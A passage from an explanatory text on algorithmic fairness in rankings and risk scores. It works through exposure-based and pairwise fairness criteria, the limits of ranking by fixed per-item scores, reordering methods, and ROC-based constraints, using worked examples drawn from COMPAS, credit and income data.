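This method is slow for long lists. Kletti, Renders and Loiseau (2022) report in *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* that the linear program takes time proportional to about $n^5$ for $n$ items. They work directly with the average exposures that lotteries can achieve, and find every best trade-off between usefulness and fairness to individual items in time proportional to $n^2\log n$. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 66,000 steps instead of 10 billion. Each of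 their lotteries needs at most $n$ rankings.

### Exposure in proportion to merit

As an alternative to equal exposure, Singh and Joachims propose making each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. The men's average relevance is 1.04 times the women's, so under this rule their average exposure should also be 1.04 times as high, but sorting makes it 1.82 times as high. This rule reduces the ranking's usefulness to the employer less than equal exposure does.

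Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the same principle to individuals. Two equally relevant drivers on a ride-hailing platform can't both be first, so Biega and colleagues require attention to be proportional to relevance only in total, over a series of rankings. Their method reorders each new list to make up for earlier shortfalls in attention, while limiting how much quality each list may lose.

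This rule has no counterpart in a single threshold decision. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 accepts applicants with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 alike, and can't partially accept them in proportion to their scores. A similar rule would replace the threshold with a lottery that accepts each applicant with probability proportional to their score.

Merit-based exposure depends on the size of the scores, even though the output is a ranking. If one item has a relevance of 0.8 and another 0.4, the first item's fair share of exposure is twice the second's. Squaring the scores raises that to four times, though it would leave a shortlist unchanged. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, leave the definition of merit to the application and allow it to be the relevance, its square or its square root.

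In practice the scale can be arbitrary. Vardasbi, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Probabilistic Permutation Graph Search*, found that about 95% of their ranking model's scores lay within an interval of 0.05. Before measuring merit, they stretched the scores for each search to run from 0 to 5 and converted them to whole grades. With merit estimated this way, both of the general-purpose search methods they compared left exposure less proportional to merit than the original ranking did, while the linear program did better. With true relevance labels, their own method came very close to exact proportionality on two of three datasets.

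Exact proportionality can also be impossible. With three people in each group, the bottom three places still bring 55% as much exposure as the top three, so a group with half the average relevance of the other always gets more than its share. Singh and Joachims's 2019 version only forbids giving more relevant items more exposure per unit of merit than less relevant ones, and allows the reverse.

Giving items attention in proportion to merit also doesn't correct a biased measure of merit. Singh and Joachims note that the men's small advantage could come from 3% of employers being biased against women. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) points out that the relevance scores may come from the same ranking model that is being examined. Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention when someone suspects a bias but can't correct it. Exposure is also only a stand-in for what people gain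 from a ranking, and *Beyond Exposure* (2026) uses income instead.

### Three items and two kinds of list

An average over many lists doesn't help much if an employer searches only once. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh (a different Singh), Kash and Ohannessian (2026) therefore measure the gap between groups in each list a user sees. They ask whether scoring every item and sorting by score can achieve the best results.

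Suppose a ranking has three equally relevant items, one from group a and two from group b, and the discounts for the three positions are 1, 0.631 and 0.5. If a's item is first, its exposure is 1 and b's average is 0.565, a gap of 0.435. If a's item is last, the gap is 0.315. If it is in the middle, its exposure is 0.631 and b's average is 0.75, so the gap is about 0.12. All three orders are equally useful, so putting a's item in the middle narrows the gap without making the ranking less useful.

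A fixed score can't produce it. The two b items have the same relevance and group, so they get the same score, and a is either above both or below both. The score also has to work for lists with two items from a and one from b:

| Rule | Gap with one a, two b | Gap with two a, one b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a always first | 0.435 | 0.315 | 0.375 |
| b always first | 0.315 | 0.435 | 0.375 |
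| Single item in the middle | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

The best rule depends on which group has only one item in the list, and a score computed separately for each item cannot take that into account.

Randomness helps a little. If every item gets the same score plus its own independent random noise, the single item is equally likely to be first, second or last, and the average gap is 0.290. When the two kinds of list are equally common, no other score with independent noise does better, because making the single item more likely to land in the middle of one kind of list makes it less likely to land in the middle of the other by at least as much.

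### The two theorems

Singh and colleagues define the usefulness $U$ of a list as the sum of each item's relevance times its discount. They define unfairness $V$ as the gap between the groups' averages of the same product, which equals the exposure gap when every item has a relevance of 1. The goal is to maximize

$$\alpha U-(1-\alpha)V,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on usefulness.

The first theorem, on fixed scores, assumes that discounts never increase down the list and that the sums of the first and last discounts, the second and second-last, and so on are not all equal. Then for every $\alpha$ below 1, there is a set of items and a way of drawing lists from it for which no fixed score achieves the best average result. This holds even if the designer knows every item's true relevance and group and how often each list occurs, so more training data can't fix it.

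The proof uses two types of item, a and b, that differ only in group. Any fixed score places all items of one type above all items of the other. Whichever type comes first, the condition on discounts means that the opposite order would give a smaller gap for some lists. For example, if the score puts a first, this happens in a list with one a and two b.

The condition excludes discounts that fall in equal steps, such as 1, 0.75 and 0.5, because reversing the blocks then makes no difference. But fixed scores still fail with these discounts in the three-item example, where the gap is 0.375 when the single item is at either end and zero when it is in the middle.

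The theorem also underestimates the loss because it compares a score only with its reversal. For lists of nine equally relevant items, it guarantees a shortfall of at least 0.05 when all the weight is on fairness. In a simulation where the best ranking could mix the groups, the shortfall was about 0.30. The shortfall shrank as the groups' relevances moved apart, because usefulness then determined the order.

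The second theorem extends the result to random scores, provided the system draws each item's score independently. It covers the *Plackett–Luce* model, the usual way to train random rankings. This model fills the list from the top, choosing each item from those that remain with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The theorem applies because adding a particular kind of independent noise to every score and then sorting produces the same distribution of rankings.

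The proof uses a list where reversing the blocks would help. With independent noise, there is always some chance that every item of one group outscores every item of the other. A ranker that follows the random score except in that event, when it reverses the blocks, has a smaller average gap than one that always follows the score.

This doesn't contradict the 2018 lottery, because the two papers average at different stages. Singh and Joachims average each item's exposure across lists before measuring the gap. Giving all three items the same score plus noise equalizes their average exposure, so it meets that criterion exactly. Singh and colleagues measure the gap in each list before averaging, so an excess in one list can't cancel a shortfall in another.

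Averaging first doesn't always make fixed scores sufficient, however. Singh and colleagues also tested lists of eight drawn from five types of item, measuring unfairness across all lists together. The most useful ranking scored 13.36. With no unfairness, the best fixed score reached 11.75, while a linear program that could treat each list differently reached 13.21. Their results for $\alpha$ of 0.8 and 0.9 can't be right, because they show fixed scores slightly ahead of a program that includes every ranking those scores can produce. The program's reported results there must therefore fall short of the true optimum, so the comparison at lower $\alpha$ is still evidence against fixed scores.

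### Reordering after scoring

The alternative is to estimate relevance first, without considering fairness, and then arrange each list as a whole. Checking every order is possible only for short lists, so Singh and colleagues use two shortcuts.

Like FA\*IR, *greedy* reordering sorts each group's items by relevance and merges the two queues. At each position, it takes whichever front item gives the better trade-off so far. In the three-item example, this finds the middle placing for both kinds of list.

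Greedy choices can miss the best order on longer lists. Suppose five equally relevant items, three from group a and two from group b, are ranked with all the weight on fairness. The greedy method places a first and b second. For third place, adding another b would make the gap so far 0.232 and adding another a would make it 0.185, so the method picks a. Its final order is a, b, a, b, a, with a gap of 0.098. The best order is a, b, b, a, a, with a gap of 0.040.

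*Beam search* avoids some of these mistakes by keeping several partial lists at once. At each position it extends every list with the best remaining item from each group, then keeps only the most promising results. In this example, keeping four lists is enough to find the best order, because the list that starts a, b, b is kept despite its poor third step. Keeping four lists also worked best in the paper's experiments.

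### The experiments

The clearest test used 50,000 artificial lists of eight items. Relevances ran from 1 to 5 and the five types of item alternated between the groups. Each list has at most 40,320 orders, so Singh and colleagues could find the true optimum and compare four methods with it:

- The best fixed score fell well short of the optimum.
- A trained Plackett–Luce model did about as well as the best fixed score.
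- Greedy reordering beat both and came close to the optimum when usefulness had more than half the weight.
- Beam search came closer still, especially when fairness had more weight.

Since the trained model matched the best fixed score, poor training probably doesn't explain its shortfall. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate each item's exposure that lets developers train for any smooth fairness measure based on exposure. Such methods can bring a model closer to the best fixed score, but they can't overcome the limits of using one score per item.

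The COMPAS test used records of 4,534 defendants and treated the tool's violence score, from 1 to 10, as relevance. The groups were African-American and Caucasian defendants. Singh and colleagues drew 10,000 lists of ten people for training and 2,000 for testing. Beam search always gave the best trade-off or tied for it. Greedy reordering matched it when usefulness had more than half the weight, and Plackett–Luce came close to the other two only when fairness had no weight.

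This comparison is less clean than the artificial one because the reordering methods used relevance estimates from gradient boosting, which flexibly combines many decision trees, while the Plackett–Luce model was linear. The two aren't equally expressive, although Singh and colleagues describe them that way. The difference seems to have mattered on film ratings, where reordering did no better than Plackett–Luce when its relevance estimates were linear, but did better when they came from gradient boosting. It probably mattered less on COMPAS, since the methods performed almost equally there when only usefulness counted.

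Vardasbi and colleagues found a related weakness in Plackett–Luce when a search is rarely repeated. Their method adjusts the probability of swapping each pair of items and keeps the best list it has tried. By one exposure measure, that single list was fairer on all three datasets than Plackett–Luce rankings averaged over 32 showings.

### What reordering costs

The extra computation is small. Sorting $m$ items takes time proportional to $m\log m$. The greedy pass adds time proportional to $m$, and keeping $B$ partial lists multiplies the time for that pass by about $B\log B$. Changing the balance between usefulness and fairness requires no retraining, whereas a Plackett–Luce model would need retraining to produce new scores.

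But the system needs to know each item's group when it builds the list, and good results depend on accurate relevance estimates. On German credit records, where those estimates were poor, Singh and colleagues had to add randomness to the order within groups. Beam search also doesn't guarantee the best order, and it did worse than greedy reordering on those records when fairness had most of the weight. An applicant may also find the result harder to understand, because their place depends on the group of everyone else in the list and no single number explains it.

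### Criteria that apply to the score itself

Singh and colleagues exclude fairness criteria that are properties of the score, such as a requirement that it reveal little about group membership. They think it "entirely plausible" that scoring is enough for these. One such criterion is that the groups' score distributions match, which lenders might use to get equal acceptance rates at every threshold. The theorems don't apply to this criterion, and a score can satisfy it completely, because it sets no requirement for any particular list. In the three-item example, giving every item the same score plus noise aligns the distributions exactly, but the average gap within each list remains 0.290.

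## Comparing pairs: a method shared by ranking, regression and scores

Rankings, salary predictions and classification scores all put people in an order, so a fairness criterion that compares people two at a time can apply to all three. Methods built for yes-or-no decisions can enforce this criterion because each comparison has only two possible results.

### AUC within and between groups

AUC, which earlier sections used to check accuracy, is the chance that a random yes case scores higher than a random no case:

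$$\text{AUC}=P(S_1>S_0),$$

where $S_1$ is the yes case's score, $S_0$ is the no case's score, and a tie counts as half. The letters stand for "area under the curve", because this chance equals the area under the ROC curve. With a no case's score as the threshold, the height of the curve is the share of yes cases that pass. Averaging that height over all the no cases gives the area.

A model can order each group perfectly and still make mistakes between groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, therefore proposed *xAUC*, the chance that a yes case from one group outranks a no case from the other:

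$$\text{xAUC}(A,B)=P(S_1^A>S_0^B).$$

Take two yes cases and two no cases in each group:

| | Yes cases | No cases |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Group B | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.10 |

AUC is 1 within each group. A's yes cases also outrank B's no cases in all four comparisons, so xAUC(A,B) is 1. But B's yes case at 0.50 is below A's no case at 0.60, so xAUC(B,A) is 0.75.

Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, with not reoffending within two years as the yes label. When a Black defendant who didn't reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the model ranked the Black defendant higher only 60.4% of the time. In the reverse comparison, it ranked the white defendant higher 81.3% of the time. These xAUCs had standard errors of about 0.02, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The AUCs within each group didn't show this gap. They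 were 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, which might suggest that the score served Black defendants slightly better. The company behind COMPAS had used this kind of within-group comparison to defend its tool after the news organisation ProPublica reported unequal error rates.

Most of the gap seems to come from white reoffenders with favourable scores. Non-reoffenders of both races outranked Black reoffenders 76.6% of the time but white reoffenders only 64.1%. A second model, trained to rank people well, had almost the same gaps.

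An xAUC gap doesn't always mean that the model is flawed. Suppose half of group A score 0.8 and half 0.4, half of group B score 0.6 and half 0.2, and every score is the person's true chance of a yes. AUC is 0.71 in both groups, but xAUC(A,B) is 0.89 and xAUC(B,A) is 0.56. The gap arises because yes cases are more common in A. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that treating such a gap as unfair requires assuming that yes cases from both groups should face similar risks of misranking even when the groups' outcome rates differ.

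They also tested a correction that reshaped only the Black defendants' scores and kept those defendants in the same order. It brought the two xAUCs to 0.724 and 0.716 and lowered overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730. Their fitted formula changes a score of 0.50 to 0.59, which would mislead anyone who reads the score as a probability, so they present xAUC mainly as a diagnostic.

### The same criterion for salaries

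Equal opportunity had no direct form for salaries, because somebody would have to decide which salaries count as a yes. Comparing pairs avoids that decision, since the higher earner in each pair is the one the model should put first. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, define the accuracy of a model $f$ on pairs from groups $i$ and $j$ as

$$A_{i>j}=P\big(f(x)>f(x')\mid y>y',\ x\in G_i,\ x'\in G_j\big),$$

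where $y$ and $y'$ are the true outcomes. With yes-or-no outcomes and two different groups, this is xAUC.

*Pairwise equal opportunity* requires $A_{i>j}$ to be the same for every pair of different groups. If the groups are women and men, the model must be as accurate on pairs where the woman earns more as on pairs where the man does. A separate criterion requires accuracy on pairs within a group to be the same for every group, which is useful when comparisons between groups are unreliable. For example, people who rate sports videos may know little about cooking videos.

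*Pairwise demographic parity* drops the condition on true outcomes and requires only that, in a pair with one member from each group, either member be equally likely to be ranked higher. A perfect predictor always satisfies pairwise equal opportunity, but it can violate pairwise parity when one group actually earns more.

### Training with pair constraints

For a ranking, Narasimhan and colleagues solve

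$$\max_f\ \text{AUC}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_{i>j}(f)-A_{k>l}(f)\le\varepsilon$$

for all $i\ne j$ and $k\ne l$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed gap. For regression, they minimize mean squared error under the same constraints. Each accuracy is the share of a set of pairs for which $f(x)-f(x')$ is positive, so it is a rate of yes answers, which is what fair-classification software already constrains. Training works as follows:

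1. Collect the pairs with different true outcomes and sort them by the groups of the higher and lower member. If there are too many, take a random sample.
2. Replace each right-or-wrong answer with a hinge function, a sloped approximation that tells the optimizer which way to move.
3. Adjust the model to improve accuracy and reduce the approximate violations, each multiplied by a weight.
4. Adjust the weights using the exact violations, so that constraints the model is breaking count for more.
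5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, save models along the way, and choose at random among a few of them for the final predictions.

Under certain assumptions, the random mixture of models meets the constraints on average, up to an error that shrinks with more rounds, but any single model in the mixture may violate them.

These are results on test data for six of the seven problems tested, with $\varepsilon=0.01$. The first four rows are ranking problems and the last two are regression problems.

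| Problem | Groups | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated search | Two artificial groups | AUC 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.28 → 0.01 |
| Finding toxic comments | With or without the word "gay" | AUC 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.10 → 0.01 |
| Finding experts | Women and men | AUC 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.96 → 0.10 |
| Finding high-crime communities | By share of Black residents | AUC 0.93 → 0.81 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Students' grades | Women and men | Squared error 0.142 → 0.143 | 0.30 → 0.02 |
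| Crime rates | By share of Black residents | Squared error 0.021 → 0.028 | 0.33 → 0.03 |

For the grades, constraining the model with a pair criterion nearly closed the gap between women and men while barely raising squared error. Without the constraint, the model scored the better student higher 80% of the time when that student was a woman and the other a man, but only 49% of the time when the man was better. With it, the rates were 67% and 65%. The gap was even wider in the expert search, where the unconstrained model largely sorted by gender. It ranked female experts above male non-experts 99% of the time, but male experts above female non-experts only 3% of the time.

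Several test gaps are well above 0.01, because meeting a constraint on the training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data. Equalizing accuracies can also lower most of them. In one simulation, Narasimhan and colleagues constrained pairs within groups as well as between them. The lowest of the four accuracies rose from 0.705 to 0.779, but the other three fell from 0.89–0.98 to 0.74–0.80. An alternative that maximizes the worst accuracies avoided most of this loss, reaching the same test gap of 0.05 with all four accuracies between 0.88 and 0.94.

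### Ordered labels

Some models sort people into ordered categories such as bad, okay, good and excellent. In *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression*, Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues (2022) extend both pair criteria to these categories. They first train a fair classifier to predict which of two people belongs in the higher category, based on the difference between their features. The classifier gives each person a score, and they then search for cut-offs between the categories that balance errors against unfairness.

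The second step needs its own fairness term because a fair score can produce unfair labels. In the earlier example, everyone in one group scored 0.5 and the other group was split evenly between 0 and 1. Each group wins half of the comparisons, so pairwise parity holds, but a threshold of 0.6 gives a positive label to no one in the first group and to half of the second.

That is the worst possible case for parity. With two labels, if the acceptance rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the difference between the groups' chances of coming out ahead is

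$$p_A(1-p_B)-p_B(1-p_A)=p_A-p_B,$$

which is the ordinary gap in acceptance rates. Kleindessner and colleagues proved that cutting a score into categories can't raise the pairwise parity gap above one half plus half the score's own gap. Pairwise equal opportunity has no such protection, and cut-offs on a perfectly fair score can produce the largest possible gap, 1.

They tested the method on 1,994 American communities, sorted into eight crime levels, and compared mostly white communities with more diverse ones. A standard model had a parity gap of 0.76 and an equal-opportunity gap of 0.58. Their method greatly reduced the equal-opportunity gap while keeping the average error similar. Enforcing parity necessarily reduced accuracy more, because the true labels had a parity gap of 0.72.

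### Age and income without groups

Comparing pairs also avoids the need to divide a continuous characteristic, such as age, into arbitrary groups. Narasimhan and colleagues did this for the share of Black residents in a community. They compared accuracy on pairs where the community with the larger share had more crime with accuracy on pairs where that community had less crime.

Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, correct a finished ranking instead. They measure unfairness by the Kendall correlation between position and the characteristic,

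$$\tau=\frac{N_{+}-N_{-}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $N_+$ counts the pairs in which the person lower in the list has the higher value, such as a greater age, and $N_-$ counts the pairs in which that person has the lower value. The algorithm swaps neighbours until $\tau$ is close enough to zero. Each swap reverses one pair and changes $N_+-N_-$ by 2, so the starting imbalance determines how many swaps it needs.

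Suppose four applicants, in order of score, are 25, 30, 41 and 52 years old. The younger person comes first in all six pairs. Three swaps of adjacent applicants can move the 25-year-old to the bottom. The younger person then comes first in three pairs and the older person in the other three, so $\tau$ is zero.

Ferrara and colleagues proved that no ranking within the chosen limit reverses fewer pairs than theirs. Every reversal counts equally in this guarantee. Moving the 52-year-old to the top also takes three swaps and makes $\tau$ zero, so the guarantee doesn't determine who is ranked first.

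A weighted version gives a smaller penalty for swapping people with similar scores, but it doesn't always minimize the total penalty. For equally spaced scores, Ferrara and colleagues conjecture that its total penalty is always less than twice the minimum. The highest ratio they found in 699,282 small cases was about 1.46. They proved a limit of about 1.21 for large lists only in a special case, where the score and the characteristic put everyone in the same order, the target is $\tau=0$ and the list length is a power of two.

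On four real datasets, the weighted version reached low correlations while changing the ranking less than methods that divide the characteristic into groups, including FA\*IR. Those methods weren't designed to reduce this correlation, so the comparison favours the weighted version. The weighted version doesn't use true outcomes, so it is a form of parity rather than equal opportunity.

### What the order of a pair leaves out

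Pair criteria depend only on who scores higher, not on how much higher. This makes them a poor guide when scores crowd near 0 and 1. In the perfect-classifier example, 10% of A and 20% of B scored 1 and everyone else scored 0, for a pairwise parity gap of 0.10. Raising B's scores of 0 to 0.001 increases that gap to 0.82, because those people now outrank everyone in A who scored 0. Every threshold above 0.001 still accepts the same people.

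The opposite problem, where a small difference in a pair measure hides a large difference at the threshold someone uses, is more dangerous. In Moslemi and Milani's matching study, HierMatch had an AUC of 93.33% for the minority and 93.94% for the majority on publication records, but the true positive rates differed noticeably at middle thresholds. Each group's ROC curve was higher than the other's in some places and lower in others, so the differences largely cancelled out in the areas under the curves.

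Even identical ROC curves wouldn't settle the matter, because the groups can reach the same point at different thresholds.

*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) shows that if two groups have equal AUCs and continuous ROC curves, the curves must cross somewhere, because otherwise one would have the larger area. Suppose a lender compares each group's good borrowers with the same pool of defaulters. Where the curves cross, both groups have the same true positive rate at the same threshold. But the proof doesn't locate the crossing, and the lender may have no use for that threshold.

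In one example, a lender using a threshold of 0.85 rejects 30% of good borrowers in one group and 60% in the other, even though the AUCs are equal. The rates match only at a threshold of 0.72, where the lender would also accept about a quarter of defaulters.

Equal xAUCs guarantee even less. Suppose scores are spread evenly over these ranges:

| | Yes cases | No cases |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
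| Group B | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 0.6 |

Both xAUCs are 0.875. At a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rates are 67% in A and 83% in B, and the false positive rates are 33% and 17%. The groups have equal true positive rates only at thresholds that accept every yes case or none. Vogel and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they equalized xAUCs on census income data. Among high earners, women then scored higher overall than men, while among low earners, men scored higher.

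### Fixing points on the ROC curve

Their solution is to constrain the part of the score range that matters. They draw a ROC curve that compares the yes cases of two groups with each other. For a share $\alpha$, find the threshold that a share $\alpha$ of A's yes cases pass, and let $\text{ROC}(\alpha)$ be the share of B's yes cases that pass it. The deviation

$$\Delta_\alpha=\text{ROC}(\alpha)-\alpha$$

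is then the gap in true positive rates at that threshold. The same calculation on no cases gives the gap in false positive rates. Training maximizes AUC minus a weighted sum of the absolute deviations at a few chosen values of $\alpha$. A lender that never expects to accept more than a quarter of good borrowers could choose 1/8 and 1/4.

If the same share of yes cases passes in groups A and B at a few thresholds, the gap between the groups is also limited at the thresholds in between. For example, one threshold might pass exactly 1/8 of the yes cases in each group, and another exactly 1/4. At any threshold between these two, both groups' rates lie between 1/8 and 1/4, so they differ by at most 1/8. Matching the rates at more closely spaced thresholds lowers this limit.

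This argument works no matter how unevenly the scores are spread, as long as there are no ties. Vogel and colleagues prove a looser bound that depends on the score densities. If scores are 100 times as dense in one place as in another, the bound multiplies the spacing between points by about 50, which makes it useless for crowded scores. The method fails when scores are exactly tied, because if every yes case scores 1, no threshold accepts an eighth of them.

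Vogel and colleagues tested constraints at 1/8 and 1/4 on COMPAS and on the income data. On COMPAS, equalizing AUCs had left slightly more errors against African-American non-reoffenders among the top quarter of scores. The point constraints almost removed that difference, with little loss of overall AUC. On the income data, they also aligned the groups over the whole range up to 1/4, but reduced accuracy more noticeably.

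### Ranking the errors instead

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, offer an alternative that needs neither pairs nor a threshold. They measure each person's error as the distance between the predicted probability and the true outcome, sort everyone by that error, and plot a curve of how each group's errors accumulate along the list. Their score, RGF, is 1 when the groups' curves coincide and falls as the curves move apart. Unlike AUC, it reflects how far off each prediction is.

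But RGF also depends heavily on the sizes of the groups. Atif and Giudici derive the difference between the curves that group sizes alone would produce. Putting it into their formula shows that, for two groups with the same distribution of errors and population shares $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, RGF is about

$$1-\frac{|\pi_A-\pi_B|}{2}.$$

With a minority of 10%, a model that is equally reliable for both groups therefore gets about 0.60. Making the minority's predictions worse can raise the score. In their simulation, adding noise to predictions for the minority roughly doubled the group's average error under logistic regression, and RGF rose from 0.586 to 0.718.

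They therefore add a test that subtracts the effect of group sizes and compares the result with random reassignments of people to groups. The test detected the added noise in all four models they tried and gave no false positives when no noise was added. On 446,902 mortgage applications from New York, it found unequal errors between racial groups in all four models. With so many applications, though, even a small difference would be statistically significant.

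Atif and Giudici's advice on which features cause the disparity is less reliable. They conclude that removing the purpose of the loan improves fairness most, because RGF rose in every model. But the test statistic, which corrects for group sizes, also rose in every model (from 19 to 41 in the random forest), so by that measure removing the feature increased the disparity.
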